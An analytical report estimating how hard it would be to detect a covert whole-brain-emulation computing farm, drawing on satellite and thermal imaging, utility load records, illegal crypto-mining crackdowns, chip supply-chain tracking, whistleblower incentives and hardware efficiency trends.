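IT power is the power of the computing equipment. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the factor of 1.2 or 1.4 that Epoch AI uses to allow for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor space, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

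For Google's cooling towers in Omaha, the model gives 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists their flow as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, or 4.396 kilowatts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%. The last step is to divide IT power by the power each chip needs. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the entire site.

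Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using these comparisons, so errors at new sites may be larger. It estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. The formula for cooling towers gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, and the equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

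An error of a factor of two would leave the number of copies in a suspected emulation farm uncertain. A site that Epoch AI's method put at 52 megawatts might have a capacity of between 26 and 104, enough for one to four copies at 20,000 chips each. Even with an exact figure, an observer would not know what the chips were computing. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

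### How much of the world's AI computing Epoch AI has located

As of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 45% of the AI computing in operation worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A year earlier, when the catalogue was new, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported a figure of 15%. Coverage therefore roughly tripled, even as the world's stock of chips grew quickly.

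The other 55% is missing mostly because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, has concentrated on the United States, and leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, not because it is hidden. The 45% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of finding a covert emulation farm. That chance could be higher, because a government could search more thoroughly than a small research group, or lower, because Epoch AI relies heavily on announcements and permits, which a covert operator would have good reason not to publish.

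The catalogue is also least complete at the sizes that matter for a single emulation. Epoch AI lists sites from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, and warns that it has missed many below 100 megawatts. A 26-megawatt site would be among the smallest listed.

Searching a whole country without a clue to the facility's location would be much harder. FAS prices commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Photographing a country the size of Egypt, about a million square kilometres, just once would cost at least $15 million, and the cheapest images might be too coarse to show cooling equipment. A government with its own satellites would not pay these prices, but it would still need to examine all the images, and clouds could hide some areas for long periods.

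### Cooling equipment at three sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten considered how data centres of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents would look from above. They compared the cooling equipment at each size with that of American commercial buildings in a 2018 survey by the US Energy Information Administration.

| H100-equivalents | Facility power | Visible cooling | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
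|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor condensers | Packaged air-conditioning on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

The 10,000-chip site would stand out because its cooling plant would be far larger than a building of that size normally needs. It would have to remove 10 megawatts of heat from 2,000 square metres, or 5 kilowatts per square metre, while an office needs roughly a tenth of a kilowatt per square metre. An analyst who sees a long row of tall cooling towers beside a small building therefore has good reason to look for an explanation. The presence of a cooling tower would not be enough to identify a data centre. Only 3% of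 US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one, but nearly all of the country's roughly six million commercial buildings are below that size, so well over 100,000 of them have towers.

A 1,000-chip site would need the kind of chiller found on a hospital, hotel, supermarket or mid-size office, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider unremarkable even on a fairly small commercial building. A 100-chip site is a single container whose condensers look like those of any shop or office with the same cooling load. Sharper images would not help much, because the equipment is the same.

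Some large data centres also can't be recognised by their cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, which Epoch expects to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

### The test behind the 10-megawatt figure

The evidence that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts comes from a program for recognising data centres that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

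Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable. A program that could find half of them would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Large cooling plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. This gives some independent support for a limit there, but it does not show how often a program or analyst would recognise a site of 6 or 8 megawatts.

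The perfect score for larger sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. Finding ten out of ten would be much weaker evidence than finding a thousand out of a thousand. Anyone testing such a program also has to use data centres whose locations are already known, and these may be easier to recognise than undiscovered ones.

A search would also produce false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, it would produce 10,000 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many sites, but checking 10,000 false leads would be far more work. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming what they find with other evidence.

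FAS is more cautious than Koopmanschap and Barten. It suggests that analysts who do not already know where to look may be unable to identify even very large data centres (at least 50 to 100 megawatts), because the buildings can be too generic. It also regards automated detection as mainly a concept for now, since a program would need many training images and would have to tell data centres from other industrial sites. Clymer's result is more encouraging, but recognising a known data centre in a picture is easier than searching a country for an unknown one.

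Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure depends on a single piece of open research and does not set a lower bound on what observers can find. Intelligence agencies may have sharper images, more frequent coverage and better programs than the public, so they may be able to find smaller facilities. An outside group searching without clues may miss facilities larger than 10 megawatts.

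### Waste heat seen from orbit

A thermal camera can show whether a data centre is running. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images from space, published an image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres. The company says the image shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a firm promoting its product, and the site is one of the largest of its kind in the United States.

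SatVu launched HotSat-2, a newer satellite with the same resolution, in March 2026. FAS expects the satellite's images to show useful details of data centres but leaves studying such images to future work. Scher and Thiergart suggest also using thermal images to compare how buildings' temperatures change over the day. Data centres run and cool their chips around the clock, so their temperature may stay within a narrow range, whereas an office cools down when people leave.

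Thermal images can also correct false reports. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50-megawatt building on the Vineland data centre campus that was supposed to have started up in October 2025. Drone photographs from March 2026 showed all its rooftop cooling in place, suggesting a working data centre, but SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, concluded from thermal images that it was not operating.

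Each pixel from such a camera is 3.5 metres across and covers about 12 square metres, so the 4,000-square-metre building for one emulation would fill about 330 pixels. A 12-metre container would fill two or three. Landsat 8, a public satellite, has thermal pixels 100 metres across, each covering two and a half times the area of the building.

Even a thermal image with enough pixels may not show what a site is used for. A bitcoin mine turns electricity into heat just as an AI data centre does, and factories and cold stores also run all night. Clouds can block the view, and it is hard to estimate a site's heat output from its surface temperature because a cooling tower carries much of the heat away as water vapour. Thermal images are therefore better for checking a suspected site than for discovering one. At 1,000 chips or fewer, they would mostly show warm equipment similar to that in many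 other buildings.

### Data centres under the sea

Underwater data centres are a useful test case for unusual locations because seawater covers the building and removes the need for cooling towers. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents undetected on the seabed. They assumed the site would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods. Companies have so far built only small underwater data centres. One near Shanghai, which is not completely submerged, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, less than a tenth of what one 20,000-chip emulation needs.

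In operation, such a site would give only weak signals. Light does not return from pods 35 metres down, and radar does not reach them. To estimate how much the waste heat would warm the water, Teague and colleagues divided the heat by the amount of water that carries it away. For a 150-megawatt cluster in a calm lake:

150 × 10^6 W ÷ (4.18 × 10^6 J/m³°C × 0.005 m/s × 300 m × 35 m) ≈ 0.7 °C

The four numbers in the brackets are the heat capacity of the water, the speed of the current, the width of the cluster and the depth of water that mixes. A satellite might detect that much warming, and in summer, when only the top layer mixes, the warming could reach 2.4 °C. But along most open coasts, the surface change would be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. HotSat-2 would not help much, because its camera lacks the pair of infrared bands that scientists use to measure sea temperature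 accurately.

Sound travels better. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and a listening device within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres could detect them. The hum would be hard to attribute, though, because ships, wind farms and offshore platforms hum at the same frequencies. Confirming the source would probably require an underwater vehicle with sonar, which would normally need the host country's consent.

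Building the site would be much more conspicuous. The pods are steel pressure vessels, which only a limited number of large shipyards can make, and satellites already monitor such yards. Perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the heavy power cables. These ships carry tracking transponders, and radar satellites can help identify vessels that have switched theirs off. Observers could still miss a cable laid before monitoring began.

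Ships would return to make repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, an emulation running on 20,000 chips would be interrupted nine or ten times a day. Not every fault needs a repair, but someone has to be on site to clean or replace an optical connection. An operator could install spare equipment instead, at considerable cost.

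Teague and colleagues conclude that a secret data centre is comparatively unlikely to be at sea, and that underground or disguised sites on land are a greater risk. Their results also suggest that monitors should look for sites under construction, since a site that is conspicuous for months while it is being built may be almost invisible afterwards.

### When the owner is hiding

The 10-megawatt limit assumes that the owner does not try to conceal the site. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that observers could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A facility of 100,000 could run five emulations at 20,000 chips each. They describe this part of their analysis as highly uncertain, and no public test has measured how often observers find deliberately hidden data centres. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting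 group, has estimated that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*.

Other sensors may help at close range. Cooling fans and compressors make sound and vibrations, and computers give off electromagnetic signals. Seismic sensors can detect activity underground, which cameras cannot. But someone has to place these instruments near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

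Satellite and aerial images are most useful when inspectors can visit suspicious sites, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025). An image might show only that a building has far more cooling than its stated purpose requires, but an inspector could go inside and see whether it contains computers.

### From one emulation to 15 chips

Dividing the detection limit by the facility power of one copy gives the number of copies that a site can run without reliable detection:

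10 MW ÷ 26 MW ≈ 0.4

The result is less than one, so an undisguised site running even one copy would be above the detection limit. Splitting a farm across several sites would not change this, since each site would still hold at least one whole emulation. Leaving the chips partly idle would make a site cooler in thermal images, but its cooling plant would look the same in photographs.

Whether satellites and aircraft could find a slowed-down emulation is less certain. If it ran slowly enough to keep most of its state in ordinary memory, it would draw at most 6 megawatts, and Clymer's sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

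The answer would be completely different if a copy needed only 15 H100s, the number that corresponds to Carlsmith's estimate. Those chips have far too little memory for an emulation, but suppose some future machine with the same 20-kilowatt draw had enough:

10 MW ÷ 20 kW = 500 copies

Even a container with 100 chips could run six copies of the emulation. A single copy would need only two servers, and an analyst would see nothing suspicious about the outside of the building.

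## What can electricity records, chip sales and informants reveal?

A utility that supplies a 26-megawatt building has a record of the load, even if the building looks ordinary from the air. The utility may not know what the customer does with the power, and it may not tell a foreign government. Chipmakers also have records of selling the 20,000 chips inside. Both kinds of record are much less useful for finding a 100-kilowatt farm, because millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity and a hundred chips are a negligible share of world sales.

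### Steady loads in utility records

An office's demand for electricity rises in the morning and falls when people leave. Computers that run all the time draw about as much power at three in the morning as at noon. Engineers describe the difference with the load factor:

load factor = average power ÷ peak power

An office that draws 100 kilowatts for ten hours a day and 20 for the other fourteen averages 53 kilowatts, so its load factor (average power divided by peak power) is 53%. A busy data centre's is much closer to 100%. An emulation's would probably be high too, even if the emulated person slept at night. Calculating the effects of spikes at synapses uses only about 0.3 megawatts of the compressed emulation's 26, so fewer spikes would hardly change the total.

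Koopmanschap and Barten list other customers with flat loads: cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, buildings with a lot of refrigeration, and factories that run continuously, such as smelters and paper mills. Above 10 megawatts, there are few enough of these to check one by one. The estimated number of data centres above that size worldwide is 335 to 1,325 (70% confidence interval), and the US government has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. An investigator could ask each large customer what it produces, and an undeclared computing site would have to explain its electricity use without a product such as metal to show.

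The same source puts the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. It has no separate count for those above 1 megawatt, so Koopmanschap and Barten can only say that there are between 1,325 and 30,000. These figures cover only buildings already labelled as data centres. A search of utility records for flat loads of 0.1 megawatts would also find supermarkets, cold stores and anything else that runs day and night. The United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial customers, and a 100-chip site could not be distinguished by its power draw from those with steady loads.

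Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a site's computing from its energy use, but warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The estimate is imprecise even when the type of chip is known. A power draw of 26 megawatts would give an inspector good reason to visit a site, but the site could hold 13,000 H100s running at their maximum rated power in an inefficient building, or about 31,000 lightly loaded ones.

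National electricity totals are much less useful than individual accounts. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to look for exaggeration, and they think a similar comparison could expose hidden data centres. But one emulation would add only 0.005% to American electricity use, which is too little to detect in a national total.

The main weakness of this method is access. A utility has to cooperate, which is unlikely if its own government runs the farm. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in the records, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power could make such sites common. However, generators need a fuel supply, and large ones may be visible from above, as the turbines at Colossus were. Where records are available, they complement satellite images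 well. They could reveal that a building that looks like a warehouse uses as much electricity as 20,000 homes.

### Illegal cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners run machines that repeat a calculation to earn newly issued coins. The machines draw steady power, and electricity is a miner's main running cost, so some miners steal it. Campaigns against them are the closest real test of whether authorities can find undeclared computing sites.

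Malaysia has run one of the largest crackdowns on illegal crypto mining. Its deputy home minister, Shamsul Anuar, told parliament in July 2026 that authorities had seized over 75,000 machines since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) puts the total at 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids up to May 2026. Coin-Turk's *Malezya 2022’den mayıs 2026’ya kadar 75 binden fazla kripto madencilik cihazına* adds that the energy ministry had counted about 14,000 illegal sites over five years, with $1.1 billion in lost electricity. It describes the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, as one of the main detectors because mining uses so much power continuously.

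The crime in most of these cases was theft. Shamsul Anuar explains in Lowyat.NET's *Deputy Home Minister* that mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator has the required licences and doesn't tamper with meters or wiring. A utility can detect theft without knowing anything about computers, by comparing the electricity it sends down a line with the amount its customers' meters record. If a farm paid for all its electricity, the two amounts would show no gap. Many of the Malaysian sites might therefore have escaped notice if their owners had bought the power. This is an inference, because the published totals don't separate the sites by how investigators found them.

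The campaign has not ended the theft. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports a deputy energy minister's estimate, given in May 2026, of the continuing annual losses. At an assumed price of RM0.50 per kilowatt-hour, the stolen electricity would amount to a constant load of 160 megawatts, or roughly 50,000 to 70,000 machines. If the minister's estimate is right, the roughly 17,000 machines that police have seized each year are between a quarter and a third of the illegal total, and miners replace many of them.

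Iran appears to find a much smaller share of its illegal mining machines. MEXC's *Iran Menyiapkan Rencana Penindakan Baru yang Menargetkan Penambangan Kripto Ilegal*, an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, reports that the country has 427,000 active machines, that over 95% are unlicensed, and that the unlicensed ones draw more than 1,400 megawatts. It doesn't explain how these figures were estimated. Odoğlu (2026), in *İran polisi*, reports that police seized 7,556 illegal machines in about four months, about 2% of the estimated number. This percentage is rough because the seizure count and the estimate may come from different years.

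MEXC attributes its figures for Tehran province to Akbar Hasan Beklou, the head of the local electricity company. His staff and the police found 104 illegal mining sites with 1,465 machines drawing a total of 3,359 kilowatts. Over 95% of the machines ran on unauthorised electricity, so theft probably helped to expose these sites too. Beklou also complained that miners often go to great lengths to hide their equipment, so Iran is a partial test of active concealment. In December 2026, Iran's parliament amended the law to make any mining without a permit illegal, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026).

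Kazakhstan offers one well-described case. Kazinform's *Казахстанец получил срок и лишился 185 млн тенге за нелегальный майнинг* reports the conviction of a man who ran 156 cryptocurrency-mining machines without a licence in Temirtau. The national financial monitoring agency described where he bought the machines, which exchange account held his cryptocurrency, and how he sold it for tenge. Kazinform does not report how the farm was first noticed, so the financial records may have helped prove the case rather than find the farm.

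The table compares the power of these sites with that of two others, described in Malay Mail's *Police seize 75 bitcoin mining machines in Teluk Intan power theft raid* (2026) and in *کشف و ضبط مرکز غیرمجاز استخراج رمز ارز* from the Iranian news agency ILNA. Only the figure for Tehran province comes directly from an official. The rest are estimates based on 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts per machine, the range implied by the two sets of Iranian figures.

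| Place | Machines | Approximate load |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, average raid | 25 | 57 to 81 kW |
| Tehran province, average site | 14 | 32 kW |
| Teluk Intan, Malaysia, one site | 75 | 170 to 250 kW |
| Tehran, one commercial unit | 110 | 250 to 360 kW |
| Temirtau, Kazakhstan, one farm | 156 | 360 to 510 kW |

Authorities can evidently find many sites smaller than 100 kilowatts when stolen power or a tip leads them there. This is consistent with Koopmanschap and Barten's argument, which concerns paying customers whose loads look ordinary. The sites authorities found also can't show how large the missed ones were.

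Miners can spread their machines among shops and rented houses because each machine works independently. An emulation on today's hardware needs about 20,000 chips in one place, drawing 300 to 800 times as much power as the average site in the Malaysian or Tehran campaigns. The mining cases are therefore weak evidence about how easily a present-day emulation could be detected. They would be much more comparable if future hardware could run an emulation on a few tens of kilowatts. Iran's experience suggests that a government might then know it had a large undeclared load spread across the country and still fail to find most of the sites.

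### Counting chips from the factory

Investigators can also trace chips to the buildings that house them. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins processors to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Building a secret factory for such chips is not feasible at present, so a covert farm has to get its chips from the same companies as everyone else.

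Public research has already traced most of the chips to someone. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If each had about as much memory as an H100, they could run:

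1,000,000 chips ÷ 20,000 chips per copy = 50 copies

If each copy kept all its synapses, the same million chips could run about 23 copies. Koopmanschap and Barten offer the figure as a rough bound on the largest hidden cluster and do not claim that such a cluster exists. Most of the missing chips are probably in the server rooms of companies that nobody has catalogued.

The true limit on covert emulation could be higher. Investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in or what it is computing, and cloud companies may not see what customers run on the chips they rent. The stock of chips is also growing. If a twentieth of the 53 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 were unaccounted for, those 2.6 million would be enough for about 130 copies. The count also excludes ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards.

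Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments should track chips, which come from fewer than twenty factories, rather than rely on finding data centres. Their main concern is that developers may learn to train one AI system across many small sites. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a state could hide a cluster of that size if it had the chips. They add that more than 80% of data-centre power goes to work other than AI, so inspecting every data centre would waste effort and intrude on sensitive government sites.

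The first of these points applies less to emulations today, because nobody has shown that one emulation can run in pieces at separate sites. A 20,000-chip building is four times the size of the clusters that worry Scher and Thiergart. But the narrow supply chain matters just as much for emulations as for AI. If authorities track every new chip from the factory, they only have to look for chips that left before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking would continue to work as violations come to require less hardware, whereas finding hidden buildings would become much harder.

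Scher and Thiergart still want governments to monitor both. Tracking chips shows that some are missing, but investigators still have to find the building where they were taken.

### How small a leak would matter

One compressed emulation would use 0.1% of the 20.2 million chips. To rule out a single copy, an accounting system would have to lose track of fewer than one chip in a thousand, and that fraction shrinks as the world's stock grows. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing, enough for 1 to 14 copies.

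Chip tracking depends on preventing smuggling, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge. The United States already bars sales of high-end AI chips to many countries, and they recommend closer tracking of resold H100s to support those controls. Specialised chips can slip past customs, as some mining hardware has. In ILNA's *فروش ماینرهای قاچاق در محدوده بازار تهران*, Tehran's economic police describe finding 123 mining machines without customs papers in a shop that claimed to sell electronics. Police traced the seller rather than a farm, so a supplier can be easier to detect than the hidden sites it equips.

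That shipment was tiny compared with the 2,500 servers one emulation would need, which is about twenty times as many machines as the shop held. An H100 server also costs far more than a mining machine. A smuggler could divide the servers among several shipments, but each extra delivery would involve more people and paperwork. The case shows that some leakage is likely, but not how often anyone could assemble thousands of smuggled servers in one building.

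Customs records could reveal a larger diversion of chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for places that import many more chips than their declared data centres need. They cite the US government's Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check buyers of military equipment before a licence is granted, before shipment and after delivery. A check after delivery would be especially useful for chips, because a false buyer would have to produce the servers or explain where they went.

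### Staff, suppliers and payments

Someone has to build, maintain and pay for a farm. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work as separate ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues warn that success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

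A simple model shows the effect of numbers. If each of n people who know about a site has a probability p of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows about a site had a 1% chance of exposing it within a year, an invented figure, a site with 200 such people would have an 87% chance of exposure in that time, and a site with ten would have a 10% chance. These calculations assume that people decide independently, but real accomplices would influence one another, and an operator would choose people it trusted. The number of people still matters because a large site needs electricians, cooling engineers and delivery drivers as well as trusted insiders. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less public attention.

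Rewards could raise p. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe three people who shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle. Iran's rewards are much smaller. MEXC reports a maximum of about $24 for a tip that leads to the seizure of mining machines, and *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reports that the authorities were still offering rewards in June 2026. A $24 reward may be enough for neighbours to report an illegal mine that causes power cuts, but an engineer who could go to prison for helping to run a secret farm would probably want much more money, as well as protection.

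Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He also suggests that intelligence agencies look for unusual hiring and chip rentals. Rentals matter because renters don't appear in records of chip purchases. Payments may be easier to follow than people, since banks in the United States already have to report suspicious transactions. Wasil and colleagues describe one such report that uncovered an international bribery scheme and led authorities to seize more than $100 million.

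Under Epoch AI's cost model, the servers and network for one compressed emulation would cost about $750 million. Few private buyers could spend that much without a bank, a supplier or a tax authority noticing. Equipment for 100 chips would cost about $4 million, an ordinary purchase for a medium-sized company. Scher writes that he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

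### Traces peculiar to emulations

A utility, chipmaker or bank would see little difference between an emulation farm and an AI data centre. The operator would have to do some things that an AI company does not, but no farm has ever existed, so we can only infer what those activities would reveal.

Scanning a brain would leave the clearest evidence. Researchers have mapped only about a millionth of a human brain in detail. Unless the technology improves enormously, a full scan would take a large laboratory with many specialised microscopes and people trained to run them. Relatively few people have this expertise, so an intelligence agency might notice if several of them went to work for an employer that published nothing. Current methods also slice preserved tissue, so there would be a dead donor whose identity and death someone had recorded.

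However, scanning happens only once per person. A thief who copied a lawful emulation would need only storage and a machine to run it, and would leave none of the traces that scanning does. Once lawful emulations are common, evidence of scanning would help authorities find people who make new emulations, but not people who run stolen ones.

A commercial farm also has to sell its work. The convicted miner in Kazakhstan sold a standard product to buyers who had no need to know him, and investigators still documented his sales. An emulated lawyer or engineer would need clients, who would discuss the work and pay invoices. A tax inspector might ask how a firm with ten employees produced as much as a firm with a thousand. The explanation could be that it used AI, though, and the discrepancy will become less suspicious as AI does more office work.

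At today's cost of $20,000 or more per hour, a farm could sell little ordinary work. An operator who wanted one person's knowledge, or someone to mistreat, would need no customers. Internet traffic would also do little to reveal a farm, since a conversation with a running copy needs no more capacity than a video call.

Unlike a mining machine, a running copy could report the farm. If it spoke to clients, it could ask one of them for help, and people who had known the original might recognise its manner or memories. Copies would be less likely to report the farm if the operator ran many copies of one loyal person, as in Shulman's superorganisms, because they would tend to make the same choice. A copy with no outside contact could tell nobody, so investigators would have to find it through the building, the hardware or the people who maintain them.

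## How fast do falling hardware costs make a farm harder to find?

The estimate of 26 megawatts for one compressed emulation assumes H100s, which date from 2022. Newer chips hold more data per watt and could already reduce the power needed to about 15 megawatts. At recent rates of improvement, one copy will need less than 10 megawatts within a few years. Satellites usually can't find facilities that use less than roughly that much power. Getting to 100 kilowatts would probably take 15 years or more without better software.

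### Computing and memory improve at different rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more computing each year. The underlying analysis covers chips sold from 2023 to 2025 and gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Computing per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The price of an H100 fell only slightly, from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. A secret buyer would pay more than the average suggests, because the average counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers.

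Computing per watt has risen more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a doubling time of three years, or a factor of 1.26 a year. A factor of 1.6 a year, or a doubling every year and a half, is faster than either estimate and is best treated as an optimistic case.

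An emulation would benefit from only part of this improvement. Epoch AI notes that raw operations per second have risen about 20% a year. Further gains came from tensor cores (the circuits for dense blocks of numbers) and less precise number formats, which don't help an emulation much.

Memory has improved less than computing over the past decade. Epoch AI compares NVIDIA's P100, launched in 2016, with the recent GB300, which costs 5.5 times as much after inflation but is about 200 times as fast. Computing per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or about 49% a year over nine years. The P100 had 16 gigabytes of memory, and the GB300 has 288 per GPU. Assuming that the two chips draw 300 and 1,400 watts:

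Memory per dollar: (288 ÷ 16) ÷ 5.5 ≈ 3.3 times, or 14% a year

Memory per watt: (288 ÷ 16) ÷ (1,400 ÷ 300) ≈ 3.9 times, or 16% a year

These rates matter because the compressed emulation fills the memory of 20,000 H100s but needs the processing power of only 8,000. If NVIDIA made the H100's processor ten times faster without changing its memory, the emulation would still need 20,000 chips.

The next table shows how many chips of each type would be needed to hold the emulation's 1.6 petabytes. The memory sizes for the H100, H200 and B200 come from *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The B300 is the GPU in a GB300. Facility power is 1.86 times chip power, the same ratio as for the H100.

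| Chip | Memory | Assumed chip power | Chips for one emulation | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 700 W | 20,000 | 26 MW |
| H200 | 141 GB | 700 W | 11,300 | 15 MW |
| B200 | 180 GB | 1,000 W | 8,900 | 17 MW |
| B300 | 288 GB | 1,400 W | 5,600 | 14 MW |

Memory per watt rose by a factor of 1.8 in about three years, or 22% a year. Nearly all of that gain came with the H200. The B200 and B300 have more memory, but their power draw rose by about the same proportion. Memory has still grown faster than computing speed since the H100, because a B300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but is only about 2.4 times as fast.

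As chips gain memory, arithmetic can become the constraint again. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so 11,300 of them would have to run at about 70% of their peak speed to keep the emulation in real time, whereas the LineShine simulation reached 1.1% of its machine's peak. The power an emulation needs can fall only as fast as the slower of the two trends, so a fall of 20% a year is more realistic than 40%.

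### How long until a copy drops below a limit?

Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. A load that starts at P megawatts will be P/g^t after t years. Setting this equal to a limit L and solving for t gives

t = ln(P/L) ÷ ln(g)

For example, at g = 1.4 a 26-megawatt emulation would reach 1 megawatt in

ln(26) ÷ ln(1.4) = 3.26 ÷ 0.336 ≈ 9.7 years

The table applies the formula to five cases. The 1.4 column follows the trend for leading AI chips, the 1.3 column is close to the older trend for GPUs, and the 1.2 column is close to the recent trend in memory per watt.

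| Case | Reduction needed | Years at g = 1.6 | g = 1.4 | g = 1.3 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One emulation, 26 MW to 10 MW | 2.6 times | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| One emulation, 26 MW to 1 MW | 26 times | 7 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| One emulation, 26 MW to 100 kW | 260 times | 12 | 17 | 21 | 30 |
| 1,000 copies on one site, 26 GW to 10 MW | 2,600 times | 17 | 23 | 30 | 43 |
| One emulation at 10^22 FLOP/s, 190 GW to 10 MW | 19,000 times | 21 | 29 | 38 | 54 |

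The years are counted from the H100's generation, so several have already passed. Even at a rate of 1.2, one emulation would need less than 10 megawatts by about 2028. The rate matters much more for the smaller limits. An emulation could run on 100 kilowatts by the mid-2030s at the fastest rate, or by the early 2050s at the slowest.

The row for 1,000 copies applies only if they all share a site. If each copy had its own building, satellites could miss the whole farm once a single copy drew less than 10 megawatts. That would happen decades before 1,000 copies could go undetected in one building.

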